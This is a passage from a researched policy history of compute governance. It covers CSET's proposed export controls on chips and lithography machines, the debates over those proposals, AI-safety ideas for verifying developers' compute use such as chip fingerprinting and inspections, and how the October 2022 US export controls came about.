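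The last row shows that a ban on EUV alone could do little. If China could still make 7 nm chips, each unit of computing would cost it less than twice what it cost its rivals. The largest training runs were doubling in size about every six months, according to the slower estimates. At that rate, a developer with the same budget and chips that cost twice as much would be about six months behind. A fivefold cost would put it about 14 months behind, and a 25-fold cost about 28 months. These estimates ignore the difficulty of linking many more chips together, which would add to the delay. But they suggest that most of the value of the lithography chokepoint lay in the immersion machines, which ASML was still free to sell. Khan and Flynn had found that the wording of the existing export rules covered EUV but missed the more advanced immersion machines.

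Khan offered fallbacks in case some allies refused. If the Dutch would not stop selling immersion machines, the United States and Japan could withhold the other machines a fab needs. Many of those machines work at several nodes, which would make the controls harder to write, and China was closer to making its own. If controls on machines failed, the United States could restrict design software instead, but he worried about piracy and the damage to American software firms.

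### Why they wanted to keep selling chips

Although CSET recommended export controls on China, Khan wrote that governments should broadly permit exports of advanced chips for peaceful, commercial uses. They should refuse sales to the Chinese military and other state bodies, supercomputing centers, and companies that worked with the military or helped to violate human rights. Khan and Flynn had said the same, and warned that even these narrower controls might be unwise until the controls on chipmaking machines had taken effect.

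The case for banning exports of chipmaking machines, rather than chips in general, was that Chinese demand was helping foreign chipmakers. China was spending about $15 billion a year on subsidies for its chip industry, while private Chinese buyers were spending hundreds of billions a year on American and allied chips. As long as they could buy the best chips abroad, they had little reason to buy inferior ones at home, and Khan argued that their purchases helped keep the foreign industry ahead. A general ban on chips would send all of that demand to Chinese fabs, whereas a ban on machines would leave the demand where it was and limit what Chinese fabs could supply.

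American export rules at the time were loose for chips and uneven for chipmaking machines. In October 2020, *U.S. Semiconductor Exports to China* (Khan 2020) reported that the general control list covered EUV machines but not GPUs, etching machines, most inspection tools or design software. Officials approved most license applications, and American exports of chipmaking machines to China more than doubled from 2014 to 2019. Stricter rules applied to particular buyers, such as the telecommunications company Huawei.

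In a box in the January 2021 paper, Khan connected the bottleneck to the worries about AI that had first drawn people like Dafoe to the subject. He proposed that the United States and its allies require sellers to report who bought advanced AI chips in countries of concern, and how many. Governments could then restrict developers they found using unsafe practices that might set off a race to cut corners. Cloud providers would have to check the identity of customers who bought very large amounts of computing, because otherwise a Chinese company could set up an American shell company and rent the chips it could not import. The box is a small part of a paper mostly about weapons, surveillance and the health of the American chip industry, but it is the clearest proposal in these studies for governing AI developers through compute. The proposal depends on China continuing to import chips, because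 a government can't count chips that its rival makes at home.

Selling to some customers and not others only works if the seller can tell them apart, and Layton (2020), in *The Art of Balancing Economic and National Security*, doubted that anyone could. Layton had co-founded China Tech Threat, an advocacy group that wanted tougher policy on Chinese technology. She argued that there was no reliable way to keep American chip technology out of Chinese weapons because of China's policy of military-civil fusion, under which companies, universities and local governments share technology with the armed forces.

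Layton sorted ten papers from think tanks, industry groups and government bodies by whether they favored no restrictions, a balance, or a full separation of the American and Chinese supply chains. She favored a balance close to CSET's, withholding chipmaking machines from Chinese firms and perhaps allowing them for American firms' fabs in China. But if she was right about military-civil fusion, her argument applied to chips as well, and a government that accepted it would find it hard to restrict only the machines.

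### What they predicted

The CSET papers contain predictions specific enough to check later:

- If the United States, Japan and the Netherlands refused to sell the machines, China would find it "nearly impossible" to develop or maintain advanced fabs for the foreseeable future (Khan and Flynn, April 2020).
- Without EUV, Chinese fabs would not get past 7 nm for the foreseeable future (the same paper).
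- China would very likely fail to build a competitive lithography industry within a decade (Khan, December 2019).
- China would not have a commercial EUV machine for at least a decade, and might never have one (Khan, January 2021).

"Foreseeable future" gives no date by which to check the claim, but the two predictions about lithography have dates, roughly the end of 2029 and the start of 2031. The first is also conditional. If the three governments sold some machines and withheld others, or did not act together, an advanced Chinese fab would not prove Khan and Flynn wrong.

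The best evidence for the first prediction was Fujian Jinhua, a Chinese maker of memory chips. In 2018 the US government accused it of stealing trade secrets from the American company Micron and cut off its supplies. Fujian Jinhua had just built a $6 billion plant and was still installing the machines. Engineers from Applied Materials, an American supplier, left the same day, and staff from two other American firms and ASML soon followed. In 2019 the plant stopped production. Khan and Flynn cited the case as proof that Chinese fabs could not find replacements. It does show that a new fab can't start up without its suppliers, but it is much weaker evidence about a fab like SMIC's, whose engineers had run their machines for years and could look for ways to get more out of them.

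The predictions about lithography rested on the view that China mainly lacked practical know-how, which engineers gain by doing the work and can't learn from blueprints. Khan admitted that he did not know how long China would need to acquire it with a concerted effort. CSET's *China's Progress in Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment*, a companion to the 2021 papers, also warned that China would find it hard to build advanced machines itself. An article in American Affairs reached a similar conclusion, citing China's late start, its shortage of trained people and the cost of keeping up as the technology advanced. Later assessments of the machine controls differ sharply. IAPS's *Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Export Controls* credits them with setting back China's AI chips significantly, while another article in American Affairs (2026) describes Chinese equipment makers as on the rise.

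### Lost sales

Chip companies had the most obvious objection, which was that they would lose sales. In March 2020 the Semiconductor Industry Association, the American industry's trade group, released a study it had commissioned from the Boston Consulting Group (BCG). The trade economist Chad Bown summarized it two months later in *Export Controls* (Bown 2020). In BCG's scenario, the United States acted alone, and foreign companies chose to work with China and buy their machines and parts from non-American suppliers. American firms would lose tens of billions of dollars a year, and with it the money for research. Their next products would be worse, and they would lose still more customers.

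BCG was working for the companies that stood to lose the sales, but some evidence supported its account. After the United States restricted sales to Huawei in May 2019, the leading American chip companies saw median revenue declines of 4 to 9 percent, according to Khan, and Huawei began buying elsewhere. The industry accepted some government involvement. In written comments to the Commerce Department in April 2021, the Semiconductor Industry Association (2021) agreed that the Biden administration should make chips a priority in its review of supply chains.

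Khan and Flynn replied that machines differ from chips, because the world will want the same number of chips wherever the fabs are. If China can't build a fab, somebody else will build it and buy the same machines. ASML's chief executive, Peter Wennink, told reporters much the same when the company lost its Chinese EUV order: "we'll ship it to customer C and country D". Khan also suggested that governments cover the losses in the meantime with research grants equal to each firm's lost gross margin (revenue minus the cost of making the goods). A firm doesn't pay to build a machine it doesn't sell, so the grant would leave it about as well off as before.

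This reply is convincing for EUV, where ASML had a queue of buyers. It is weaker for older machines, because China's subsidies were paying for some fabs that might not have been built elsewhere. It doesn't apply to chips, because no new customer appears elsewhere when Nvidia loses a sale in China. Nvidia got about a quarter of its revenue from China, and Khan accepted that broad controls on chips could do the American industry severe and irreparable harm.

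### Allies who might sell instead

The cost to American firms depended mostly on whether other countries joined in, and Bown doubted that the Trump administration could persuade them. His example was a rule Washington was considering that would stop TSMC from using American machines to make chips for Huawei. TSMC could either give up Huawei as a customer or replace the American machines with Japanese or South Korean ones. If it replaced them, the rule would hurt American machine makers and Huawei would still get its chips.

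Bown also described COCOM, the committee through which the United States and its allies agreed during the Cold War on what not to sell to the Soviet bloc. It worked by consensus, so any member could block a new control. The United States often wanted stricter rules than the Europeans, who had more trade to lose. In the 1980s a Japanese and a Norwegian company broke the rules by selling the Soviet Union technology for quieter submarine propellers. Congress wanted to punish the two companies, but the Reagan administration resisted, partly because it feared that other governments would leave COCOM if the penalties were too harsh.

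The CSET researchers agreed that the United States should not act alone if it could avoid it. Khan wrote that either all the producing countries should apply a control or none should. For the most important chipmaking machines, three governments would be enough, compared with the 42 in the Wassenaar Arrangement, which had succeeded COCOM and included Russia. He also thought that the Dutch and the Japanese would be more willing to restrict their lithography machines if the United States restricted its own chipmaking machines.

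Events in 2018 and 2020 supported this side of the argument. ASML pulled its staff out of Fujian Jinhua, though the American ban did not clearly require it to. Executives at Japanese machine makers said they would not sell to Chinese firms on the American blacklist either. When the Huawei rule took effect in 2020, TSMC obeyed it because no advanced fab could run without American machines. This was evidence that allied companies would follow Washington when they depended on American machines and the target was one or two Chinese firms. It was still uncertain whether they would do so against the whole Chinese market, which provided 15 percent of ASML's revenue and 28 percent of Nikon's.

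### A reason for China to build its own

Bown and Flynn disagreed about much, but both thought that cutting Chinese companies off from chips would drive China toward self-reliance. Bown noted that the threats to Huawei and ZTE, another Chinese telecommunications company, had shown Beijing how vulnerable its firms were, and he thought Beijing might respond with an even more aggressive industrial policy.

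The usual reply to the objection that controls would push China to build its own chip industry is that China had already decided to build one. Its government announced the goal in 2014 and 2015 and planned to spend $150 billion on it over ten years. *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, a much later report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), made this point. Naura, a leading Chinese equipment maker, got $1.3 billion in state support in 2021, the year before the first broad controls. The same report finds that China progressed most in types of equipment that nobody had restricted. That is some evidence against the objection, although governments tend to restrict the machines that are hardest to make, so progress in those would probably be slower anyway. CSET's *Rewiring the Chip Landscape*, also a later piece, attributes the recent gains of Chinese equipment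 makers to both state money and the foreign restrictions.

Before the controls, Chinese equipment makers had plans and money but few customers, because a Chinese fab that could buy from ASML or Applied Materials had no reason to put up with a worse Chinese machine. Controls on machines would give them customers, and with customers, more chances to improve. The CSET researchers were betting that competitive machines were so hard to make that this wouldn't matter for a decade or so.

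Khan discussed a case in which China held the chokepoint. In 2010 it briefly curbed exports of rare earths, metals that chipmakers and many other manufacturers need. Its share of world rare-earth mining fell from 97 percent to 71 percent by 2018, as mines opened or reopened elsewhere. Khan used the case to show that Chinese retaliation would be bearable, but it also shows buyers responding to a restriction by finding other suppliers, as the critics expected China to do. Even so, China still refined almost all of the world's rare earths a decade later. Other countries had replaced the easier step, mining, but not the harder one, refining, which is roughly what CSET's argument about lithography would predict.

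### Anderljung's warning

People concerned with the long-term governance of AI had a further reason to hesitate over export controls, which could make it harder to get the Chinese agreement that rules on dangerous AI systems would eventually need. Anderljung thought that if governments treated compute mainly as a weapon in a contest between states, they might lose the chance to use it for global rules later. He also saw advantages in preserving the bottleneck, since countries that depend on each other for chips have more to lose from a war, and a few allied governments could agree on monitoring more easily than many rivals could. MERICS's *Mapping China's place in the global semiconductor industry* (2021) warned more generally of the trade-offs and "daunting expense" of turning the supply chain into a weapon or moving it home.

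Most of these advantages depend on China continuing to buy. Anderljung therefore thought the United States should use the bottleneck sparingly, at least at first. He saw its main value in mutual dependence and in being able to track China's advanced chips. But he guessed that American policymakers would "find it very difficult not to over utilize the tool", given the political mood in Washington and the common belief that Chinese companies pass everything to the military. If they overused it, they would force China to invest heavily in its own industry. He wrote this in June 2021, 16 months before the United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China.

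Anderljung was not certain that the United States could credibly assure Chinese companies doing civilian work that they would keep getting chips, though it had shown restraint before, when it allowed some supercomputers to go to the Soviet Union during the Cold War. The CSET plan needed such assurances because Chinese companies would keep relying on foreign chips only if they expected sales to continue. Huawei had stockpiled American parts for a year before it was cut off.

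## What did AI safety researchers want to do with compute besides restrict it?

CSET's studies were mainly about who should be able to buy chips and chipmaking machines. Researchers who worried chiefly about AI safety mostly wanted to let developers keep their chips and find out what they did with them. Anderljung, for example, hoped the United States would use the bottleneck mainly to track chips, and similar proposals had begun to appear a year earlier.

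### Checking what developers say

By 2020 many AI companies had published ethical principles, but outsiders had little way of telling whether the companies followed them. In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), Brundage, Avin and colleagues asked what evidence a developer could offer. The paper grew out of an April 2019 workshop, and its 59 authors include Dafoe, Clark, Sastry and Anderljung, as well as Khan and Flynn of CSET. They wanted, among other things, a way for a developer to verify that its competitors were not cutting corners on safety. A lab in a race has more reason to slow down for safety work if it can see its rivals doing the same.

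Three of the ten recommendations in "Toward Trustworthy AI Development" (2020) were about hardware. One was that chip companies and academics should build security features into AI chips. Many ordinary processors have a secure enclave, an isolated area that an intruder can't easily read or change even after breaking into the rest of the machine. AI chips had no equivalent. With one, a company could prove that it had kept its customers' data private, or that a model could not leave a particular chip, which would make the model much harder to steal. But designers would have to pay for new security work in every generation of chips, and enclaves slow computing down. When one team trained a small image-recognition network inside an enclave on an ordinary processor, each pass through the data took 12.9 minutes instead of 12.3, and the network was slightly less accurate. Researchers had also already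 found ways to break some enclaves.

Brundage and colleagues also wanted at least one AI company to account in great detail for all the compute used in a single project. An auditor who knew how much compute a company had could compare that with what it reported for the project, and ask what the rest of the chips were doing. One difficulty was how to treat a project that starts from an existing model. Brundage and colleagues did not want to require such detailed accounts from everyone, and they weren't sure who should see them, since companies have trade secrets to protect.

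In 2022, CSET called for a common standard for measuring compute. Compute had no equivalent of the shared accounting rules companies use for money, and even divisions of the same large company sometimes counted it differently. CSET wanted standards bodies such as NIST, ISO and IEEE to work out rules with companies that already tracked their own use. A standard would let companies apply stricter tests to larger models. Companies also had a commercial reason to cooperate, because a standard would help them manage budgets and measure carbon emissions, but progress was slow. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) mentions only two earlier sets of public guidelines, one from an association of large technology companies and the other still a draft.

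The third hardware recommendation was that governments pay for academics' compute, so people with no financial stake could check companies' claims about large models. Brundage and colleagues were modest about how much any of this would achieve, because it is much easier to verify a system's score on one safety test than to verify that the system is safe.

### What a government could learn as a customer

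Jess Whittlestone of CSER and Jack Clark, who had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, argued in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021) that governments should measure AI development continuously, as they measure inflation or road traffic. They thought convening experts whenever a problem came up was too slow.

Compute was one item on a long list. Officials would estimate how much of the world's talent, data and computing resources each company or country controlled, to learn whom they might need to regulate. They could work out how much compute published results had used from the papers, as Amodei and Hernandez had done. If the cost of important experiments rose ten- or a hundredfold, the government would know it had to fund some academics to work at that scale.

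The testing part of the plan had a precedent in 2019, when NIST, the US standards agency, tested more than a hundred facial-recognition systems and found that many worked better for some demographic groups than for others. Whittlestone and Clark did not want officials to have more access to a company than an ordinary customer has. So their system could have found flaws in products on sale, but it would have missed any training run that a company kept secret, including the push toward superhuman abilities that Dafoe had asked his readers to imagine.

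### Customers and duties

Cloud companies know more than the public does about who is using computing power and for what. Brundage and colleagues thought they were a promising place to intervene because each serves many customers, including large AI laboratories. Some companies already had rules on acceptable use and checked who their customers were, as banks do to prevent money laundering. The researchers suggested extending these checks to cover misuse of AI and creating a forum where providers could share what they learned about detecting it.

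Anderljung and Carlier's list of research ideas weighs the benefits and drawbacks of cloud providers taking responsibility for what runs on their machines. Such a provider would have to build systems that showed how much compute each customer had, and it could then set a cap. Small steps like these might make later rules easier to introduce, but they might also annoy providers into resisting, and monitoring would reduce customers' privacy. Nobody knew how well a provider could tell what a customer was computing, as opposed to how much. Cloud checks would also miss developers who owned their chips, and Anderljung thought these might include the riskiest ones.

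Shahar Avin, a researcher at CSER, proposed regulation that would cover both kinds of developer. He never published the proposal, but Anderljung summarized it in the same list. The more compute a developer had, the more rules and checks it would face. Developers with large amounts would have to report what they were using it for. Lying in a report would be illegal, and the regulator would make spot checks. The proposal needed a legislature to pass it and a regulator able to judge the reports, and no country had either.

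Heim and Anderljung gave reasons for scaling duties with compute in *Future of Compute Review* (2022), their August response to a British government call for evidence. They treated compute as a rough guide to how much care a project needs, since more capable models can do more good and more harm. They expected compute to become a more useful guide over the next few decades, which suggests they didn't think rules were urgent.

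Their submission also describes a case that such a scale would probably miss, because specialized programs can need little compute. Scientists who used AI to discover drugs set their program to look for toxic molecules instead of safe ones, and it proposed several that it predicted to be more poisonous than known chemical weapons.

The British review gave the risks of compute-intensive AI one short paragraph and made no recommendations about them. In *Response to the UK's Future of Compute Review*, Whittlestone, Avin and colleagues called this a missed opportunity. They asked the government to require companies to report training runs above a very high compute threshold, perhaps starting with a voluntary trial, and to consider licensing such runs later. They also wanted cloud providers to check the identity of their largest AI customers, which they expected to affect only a handful. Governments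 later wrote compute thresholds into law.

### Compute as a grant

Several governments were already considering giving compute away. In 2021 the US Congress set up a task force to plan a National AI Research Resource, which would give academics computing power and data. Private laboratories had trained every record-setting model since 2016, and many people worried that universities could no longer study the most important systems.

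GovAI researchers were sympathetic, but Anderljung wondered why governments should give out compute instead of money. Scientists usually know what they need, and an academic who is judged by citations may get more from another postdoc than from a large training run. But a government can buy compute in bulk at a lower price, and some universities make it hard for their staff to buy any.

In *Compute Funds and Pre-trained Models* (2022), Anderljung, Heim and Shevlane argued that academics needed access to existing models at least as much as they needed chips. They estimated that a study of anti-Muslim bias in GPT-3 had probably taken less than $100 of compute. For about $9.5 million, the cost of training one model the size of Gopher, the government could give each of the roughly 19,000 AI doctoral students in the United States $500 of compute. Under their proposal, a government research resource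 would host large models on its own servers, so that researchers could query and adapt the models but not download them, and staff could watch for misuse. Getting the models would be difficult. Companies might provide them in exchange for payment, or because they wanted outside testing to win customers' trust, but the government could not count on either.

A compute fund also conflicts with the wish to monitor large training runs closely, because it lets more people carry them out. To address this, Heim and Anderljung recommended that larger grants of compute come with more review of the risks, both in their submission to the British review and in an earlier one to the American planners. This would have been a small version of the sliding scale, and easier to introduce than Avin's because a government can set the terms of its own grants.

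### Catching a Chinchilla

All these proposals relied on developers to tell the truth, or on a provider or regulator to notice when they did not. A rival state would need stronger guarantees. On October 5, 2022, two days before the United States announced its chip controls, Cullen (2022) wrote in *Tracking Compute Stocks and Flows* that people working on the governance of very advanced AI had "recently converged on compute governance". Cullen suggested numbering every regulated chip and requiring owners to declare their chips and any transfers, and asked readers for precedents other than nuclear material, firearms and cars. *The Closing Window* (2026) still lists mandatory reporting of hardware stockpiles among the minimum requirements governments should impose.

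A register of chips shows who could train a large model, but not who has done so. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, published in March of that year, worked out the fullest scheme for closing this gap. Yonadav Shavit, then at Harvard, wanted inspectors to be able to tell permitted training from forbidden training on the same chips. He assumed a developer who would break the rules only if it could expect to get away with it. The rules might limit total compute, ban certain training data, or require approval for models that pass some test of ability. His scheme has three steps:

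1. **Chips log evidence.** At random moments, software built into each AI chip records a short fingerprint of the part of the model that the chip is holding. The developer keeps the full copy.
2. **Developers prove what they trained.** For each fingerprint, the developer must produce a record of the training that led to it, including the data and settings. Inspectors check the record by repeating small pieces of the training on computers that both sides trust, so the developer's secrets stay private.
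3. **The supply chain accounts for chips.** Governments follow every chip from the fab to its owner and keep a directory, so that nobody can build up a hidden stock. Inspectors visit a random sample of chips to confirm that the owner still has them and has not tampered with the logs.

Inspectors don't need to see every chip, because one chip with the wrong fingerprint is enough to expose a training run. Suppose the limit is about 10²⁵ operations and a developer goes on to twice that. Doing the second half in 30 days would take about 3,800 H100s. If the world has ten million such chips, and each logs a fingerprint every ten days on average, a random inspection finds incriminating evidence about once in 2,750 tries. Inspectors would need about 6,300 tries a month to have a 90 percent chance of finding it, because:

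(1 − 1/2,750)^6,300 ≈ 0.1

That comes to about 77,000 inspections a year. Shavit's estimates for other sizes of training run show how quickly the burden grows when the limit is lower:

| Size of the training run | Operations | Inspections a year among 100,000 chips | Inspections a year among 10 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 24,300 | 2.4 million |
| PaLM, a 2022 Google model | 2.6 × 10²⁴ | 2,980 | 299,000 |
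| Hypothetical model with 280 billion parameters | 9.9 × 10²⁴ | 771 | 77,200 |
| Hypothetical model with 1 trillion parameters | 1.3 × 10²⁶ | 60 | 6,020 |

Faster chips make inspection harder, because a developer needs fewer of them and inspectors are less likely to find one. Shavit estimated that enforcing a limit of 10²⁵ operations would take 232,000 inspections a year if chips were three times as fast as the H100. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, that would take 232 people, compared with the 280 active inspectors the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. Better algorithms also make inspection harder, because a regulator has to keep lowering the limit to catch models with a given ability.

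Shavit presented his scheme as a design with unsolved problems, some of them serious. Nobody knew how to stop a determined developer from inventing a training record that matched the fingerprints, and researchers had already fooled earlier methods of checking such records. A chip can't easily detect whether it is running AI training or other heavy computing, such as climate modeling, so owners would have to be able to exempt some chips, and the guarantee would cover only the rest. Companies had already sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips, many without the necessary security features. The scheme also wouldn't stop copies of a forbidden model from spreading once the model existed.

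### Two camps and one lever

*To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (2024), published by CNAS, a Washington think tank that works on defense, names limiting misuse, supporting domestic industry and competing geopolitically as goals that governments pursue through compute. Safety researchers cared most about misuse and accidents, and wanted to use compute to see what developers were doing, set common rules and verify agreements between rivals. Security analysts cared most about competition, and wanted the United States and its allies to stay ahead of China for as long as possible.

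For several years the two camps could support many of the same policies. Both wanted chipmaking to stay concentrated. The controls Khan proposed would have kept China dependent on foreign fabs, and Shavit's directory was feasible partly because fewer than two dozen fabs in the world could make chips at 14 nanometers or below in 2023. Both also wanted to track chips. Khan had proposed that sellers report who bought them, and Shavit expected the tracking needed to enforce export controls to help with verification later. Even GovAI's 2022 advice to the British government included working with allies to secure the supply of chips.

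The camps also shared people and some arguments. Anderljung and Carlier told readers interested in compute to contact Brundage, Avin or Khan. They also listed an American lead over China as a possible safety benefit, on the theory that a race is less dangerous when the leader is far ahead, but called this point more controversial than the others.

The conflict was over China's participation, because verification, unlike an export control, requires the target's consent. Shavit described his scheme as "fundamentally non-coercive". China would have to let inspectors examine its chips, and it would have little reason to do so for the benefit of governments that refused to sell it any. Shavit therefore proposed that Washington might lift some of its restrictions if the United States and China could agree on acceptable uses for advanced chips and China could prove that it kept to them.

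CSET's researchers could have accepted part of this, because they wanted to keep selling chips for civilian use. Someone who wanted to hold back Chinese AI in general could not, since even chips used as agreed would help China catch up. Restricting chips first and negotiating later might give Washington something to offer, but it would also push China to build its own chip industry. Shavit expected governments to detect new fabs partly by watching sales of lithography equipment. If China learned to make that equipment itself, other countries would lose one of their best ways of finding Chinese fabs, and a treaty would depend more on China's willingness to declare them.

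## How did the argument reach the US export controls of October 2022?

In April 2018, before CSET existed, the US government showed how badly losing American suppliers could hurt a large Chinese company. The Commerce Department banned American firms from selling to ZTE for seven years because ZTE had broken a settlement over illegal sales to Iran and North Korea. ZTE halted its main operations within weeks. President Trump then intervened, and the company got its suppliers back in July after agreeing to pay a $1 billion fine.

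That August Trump signed a defense law that laid the groundwork for the later controls in three ways. One part, the Export Control Reform Act, gave the Commerce Department a permanent legal basis for controls that had rested on presidential emergency powers. The law also barred the government from buying Huawei and ZTE equipment, a step that Phenomenal World (2025) traces to the administration's 2017 security strategy, which treated China's economic rise as a military threat. Finally, it created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) to advise on AI and defense. Congress had chips and AI in mind from the start. *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority* (Allen and Goldston, 2025) quotes the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee arguing that the export control act would help keep both from adversaries such as Beijing.

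### One company at a time

In May 2019 the Commerce Department put Huawei on its Entity List, which names foreign organizations that nobody may supply with American goods without a license. This hurt Huawei much less than officials had promised, because American companies kept shipping goods they made outside the United States, reasoning that these were not American exports. In The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025), which is based on interviews with more than two dozen current and former officials, CSIS analyst Gregory Allen calls the episode "a humbling experience" for the administration. Also in 2019, Washington persuaded the Dutch government to block the sale of an EUV machine to China.

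The department closed the gap in 2020 by widening its foreign direct product rule, which extends American export law to goods made abroad with American technology. This let it bar TSMC from making chips for Huawei in Taiwan. In December 2020 it put SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, on the Entity List. Officials justified these steps by citing sanctions violations and links to the Chinese military, without relying on any theory about AI training.

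### From the think tanks to the White House

Chris McGuire, who led research at the NSCAI, told The Wire China that his group realized the United States held a chokepoint in the chip supply chain, and that Trump's officials had shown they had the legal tools to use it. The commission's final report, in March 2021, recommended export controls on China. That July, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, warned the commission's summit about rivals who dominate critical supply chains and use that dominance to coerce others (*Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, 2021). In October 2022, his staff used American dominance in chips in much the same way.

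Allen considers CSET and the NSCAI the two most influential outside groups in this debate. They were not independent of each other, since Jason Matheny sat on the commission while he ran CSET. By 2021 people from both had joined the new administration:

| | Before | In the Biden administration |
|---|---|---|
| Jason Matheny | Head of CSET and NSCAI commissioner | Senior White House technology posts |
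| Tarun Chhabra | CSET | Senior director for technology and national security, National Security Council |
| Saif Khan | CSET research fellow | Director for technology and national security, National Security Council |
| Ben Buchanan | CSET faculty fellow | Director for technology and national security, National Security Council, later special adviser on AI |
| Chris McGuire | Head of research at the NSCAI | White House technology staff |

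The National Security Council is the president's staff for foreign and security policy. According to The Wire China, the group had instructions to begin work on chipmaking equipment during the transition, before Biden took office. It soon extended the plan to AI chips. Several former officials describe Chhabra as a key architect of the policy because he got the departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and State to cooperate.

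Buchanan had told the Senate in 2019 that hardware was the right target for any AI export controls. In ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, an interview recorded in late 2025, he says he became firmly convinced of the importance of computing power between 2018 and 2020. He calls the scaling-law paper by Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues probably the strongest technical signal, and thinks GPT-3 added more evidence a few months later. He recalls that this was enough to convince him and others who were about to join the administration. They could not prove their case in 2021, when the rest of the government was busy with COVID and Afghanistan, but Sullivan heard them out. Buchanan's recollection is the most direct link on record between scaling research and the controls, though it comes from someone who is proud of the result.

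Biden approved the plan by early 2022. He asked his staff to keep the controls narrow and "use a scalpel", though on technological competition with China in general he told them to "go for the jugular". Two developments then sped up the controls. Officials wanted to act before Chinese companies could buy Nvidia's H100, which was about to enter full production. In August, China fired missiles into the waters around Taiwan after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited the island. A former official said the exercises made the need to act quickly clearer, though the controls were not a response to them. That month the government told Nvidia that it would need a license to sell the H100 or its predecessor, the A100, to China.

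Sullivan explained the new thinking on September 16, at a summit held by a private group that carried on the NSCAI's work. The United States had been content to stay "a couple of generations ahead" of its rivals in certain key technologies, but Sullivan now wanted "as large of a lead as possible" in foundational ones, such as advanced logic and memory chips (Sullivan 2022, *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*). He said the technology controls imposed on Russia after it invaded Ukraine in February proved that export controls could damage an adversary as well as deny it technology. The plans for China had helped produce the Russia controls. At a Christmas party in 2021, as Russian troops gathered on the border, Sullivan had reportedly asked why the United States would not do to Russia what it was planning to do to China.

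### What the rule did

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued the rule on October 7, 2022. It skipped the usual public consultation on new technology controls, citing urgency, and asked for comments afterward. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) gives these limits:

| What needs a license | Limit | In force from |
|---|---|---|
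| Chips sold to China | Transfer rate of 600 gigabytes a second or more, and a speed score of 4,800 or more | October 21 |
| Chips and parts for a supercomputer in China | 100 petaflops at 64 bits or 200 at 32 bits, within 41,600 cubic feet | October 21 |
| Supplies for fabs in China that make logic chips | 16 or 14 nm and below, or any nonplanar transistor | October 7 |
| Supplies for fabs in China that make working memory (DRAM) | 18 nm or less | October 7 |
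| Supplies for fabs in China that make storage memory (NAND) | 128 layers or more | October 7 |
| Help from Americans to any of these fabs | The same limits | October 12 |

A chip's speed score is the number of operations it can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operand. Multiplying by the bits prevents a seller from escaping the limit by quoting the speed at a higher precision, where the chip performs fewer operations. The A100 performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so it scores 4,992, just above the limit of 4,800. Its links to other chips carry 600 gigabytes a second, which is exactly the limit for links. The officials almost certainly chose those limits with the A100 in mind. The V100s used to train GPT-3 score only about 2,000.

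A seller needed a license only for chips that reached both limits. The limit on transfer rate singled out chips suited to large training clusters and exempted gaming chips, even very fast ones, because their links are much slower. It also meant that Nvidia could easily avoid the rule by slowing only a chip's links. The company soon offered Chinese customers the A800, which calculates as fast as the A100 but has links that carry only 400 gigabytes a second. Buchanan has since said that he would have preferred a different measure, which his colleagues adopted when they tightened the rule a year later.

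The limit on supercomputers was meant to stop a buyer from combining many less powerful chips. The rule defined a supercomputer as a system that performs at least 200 petaflops, or 2 × 10¹⁷ operations a second, at 32 bits and fits in a room of about 6,400 square feet with racks six and a half feet high. A V100 performs about 16 trillion of these operations a second, so 12,500 of them would reach the limit. The roughly 4,000 that OpenAI probably used for GPT-3 come to about 64 petaflops. The rule was aimed at the larger clusters that would follow, so a Chinese company that was not on the Entity List could still have bought a copy of GPT-3's cluster two years after GPT-3 appeared.

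Under the rule, anyone who knew that a fab in China made chips beyond the limits needed a license to send it any item subject to American export law, including machines and spare parts. The bureau would presume that it should refuse licenses for Chinese-owned fabs, but would decide case by case for fabs whose owners, such as Samsung and TSMC, were from the United States or an allied country. The rule also covered supplies for Chinese companies that built chipmaking machines. This partly answered the objection that controls on machines would lead China to develop its own, because Chinese equipment makers also relied on foreign parts.

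Chip fabs need people to install and repair their machines. American law already let the government stop its citizens from supporting foreign programs to build nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. The bureau announced that work for an advanced Chinese fab could count as such support because advanced chips help to design weapons, even if nobody could tell what a particular chip was for. Allen and Goldston call this a novel judgment. The restriction applied to green card holders as well as citizens, and to servicing foreign machines as well as American ones.

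The last part used the tool developed against Huawei. A chip made in Taiwan or South Korea now came under American law if it was above the limits, was going to China, and was the product of certain American software, technology or machines. Every high-end chip in the world has some connection to the United States, according to *United States Announces Export Controls*, a law journal's account of the rule, so the rule covered the whole supply. The bureau applied similar terms to foreign parts for Chinese supercomputers, and to a wider range of foreign goods going to 28 Chinese organizations already on the Entity List. These included seven national supercomputing centers, and surveillance and facial-recognition companies such as Dahua, SenseTime and Megvii.

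The officials did not use this tool against foreign chipmaking machines. The administration chose to negotiate with the Dutch and the Japanese instead of imposing a blanket ban, which Buchanan describes as the more aggressive option. Restricting ASML's immersion machines, which the CSET studies had identified as the most valuable part of the chokepoint, therefore depended on those talks.

### Stricter than the advice

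In some respects the rule closely followed CSET's proposals. The officials, including Khan, set the threshold for logic chips at 16 nm, one of the two Khan had preferred in January 2021. CSET had also wanted to deny chips to supercomputing centers and to companies that helped violate human rights, and the list of 28 was used to do this.

CSET had advised governments to keep allowing sales of advanced chips for commercial use, partly so that China would have less reason to build its own. But the bureau would now refuse by default to license sales to any buyer in China, whatever the purpose. Doug O'Laughlin, president of the consultancy SemiAnalysis, told The Wire China that this was one of the biggest surprises and called it "a strangling". Khan and Flynn had also wanted the controls on machines to take effect before any on chips, but the government introduced both within two weeks.

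Like Layton in 2020, the bureau justified controls by saying that China's policy of military-civil fusion made it harder to tell which goods would end up in restricted uses. The officials controlled only the fastest chips, which limited both the harm to honest Chinese companies and the new customers that Chinese chipmakers would gain. Most of China's chip imports continued as before.

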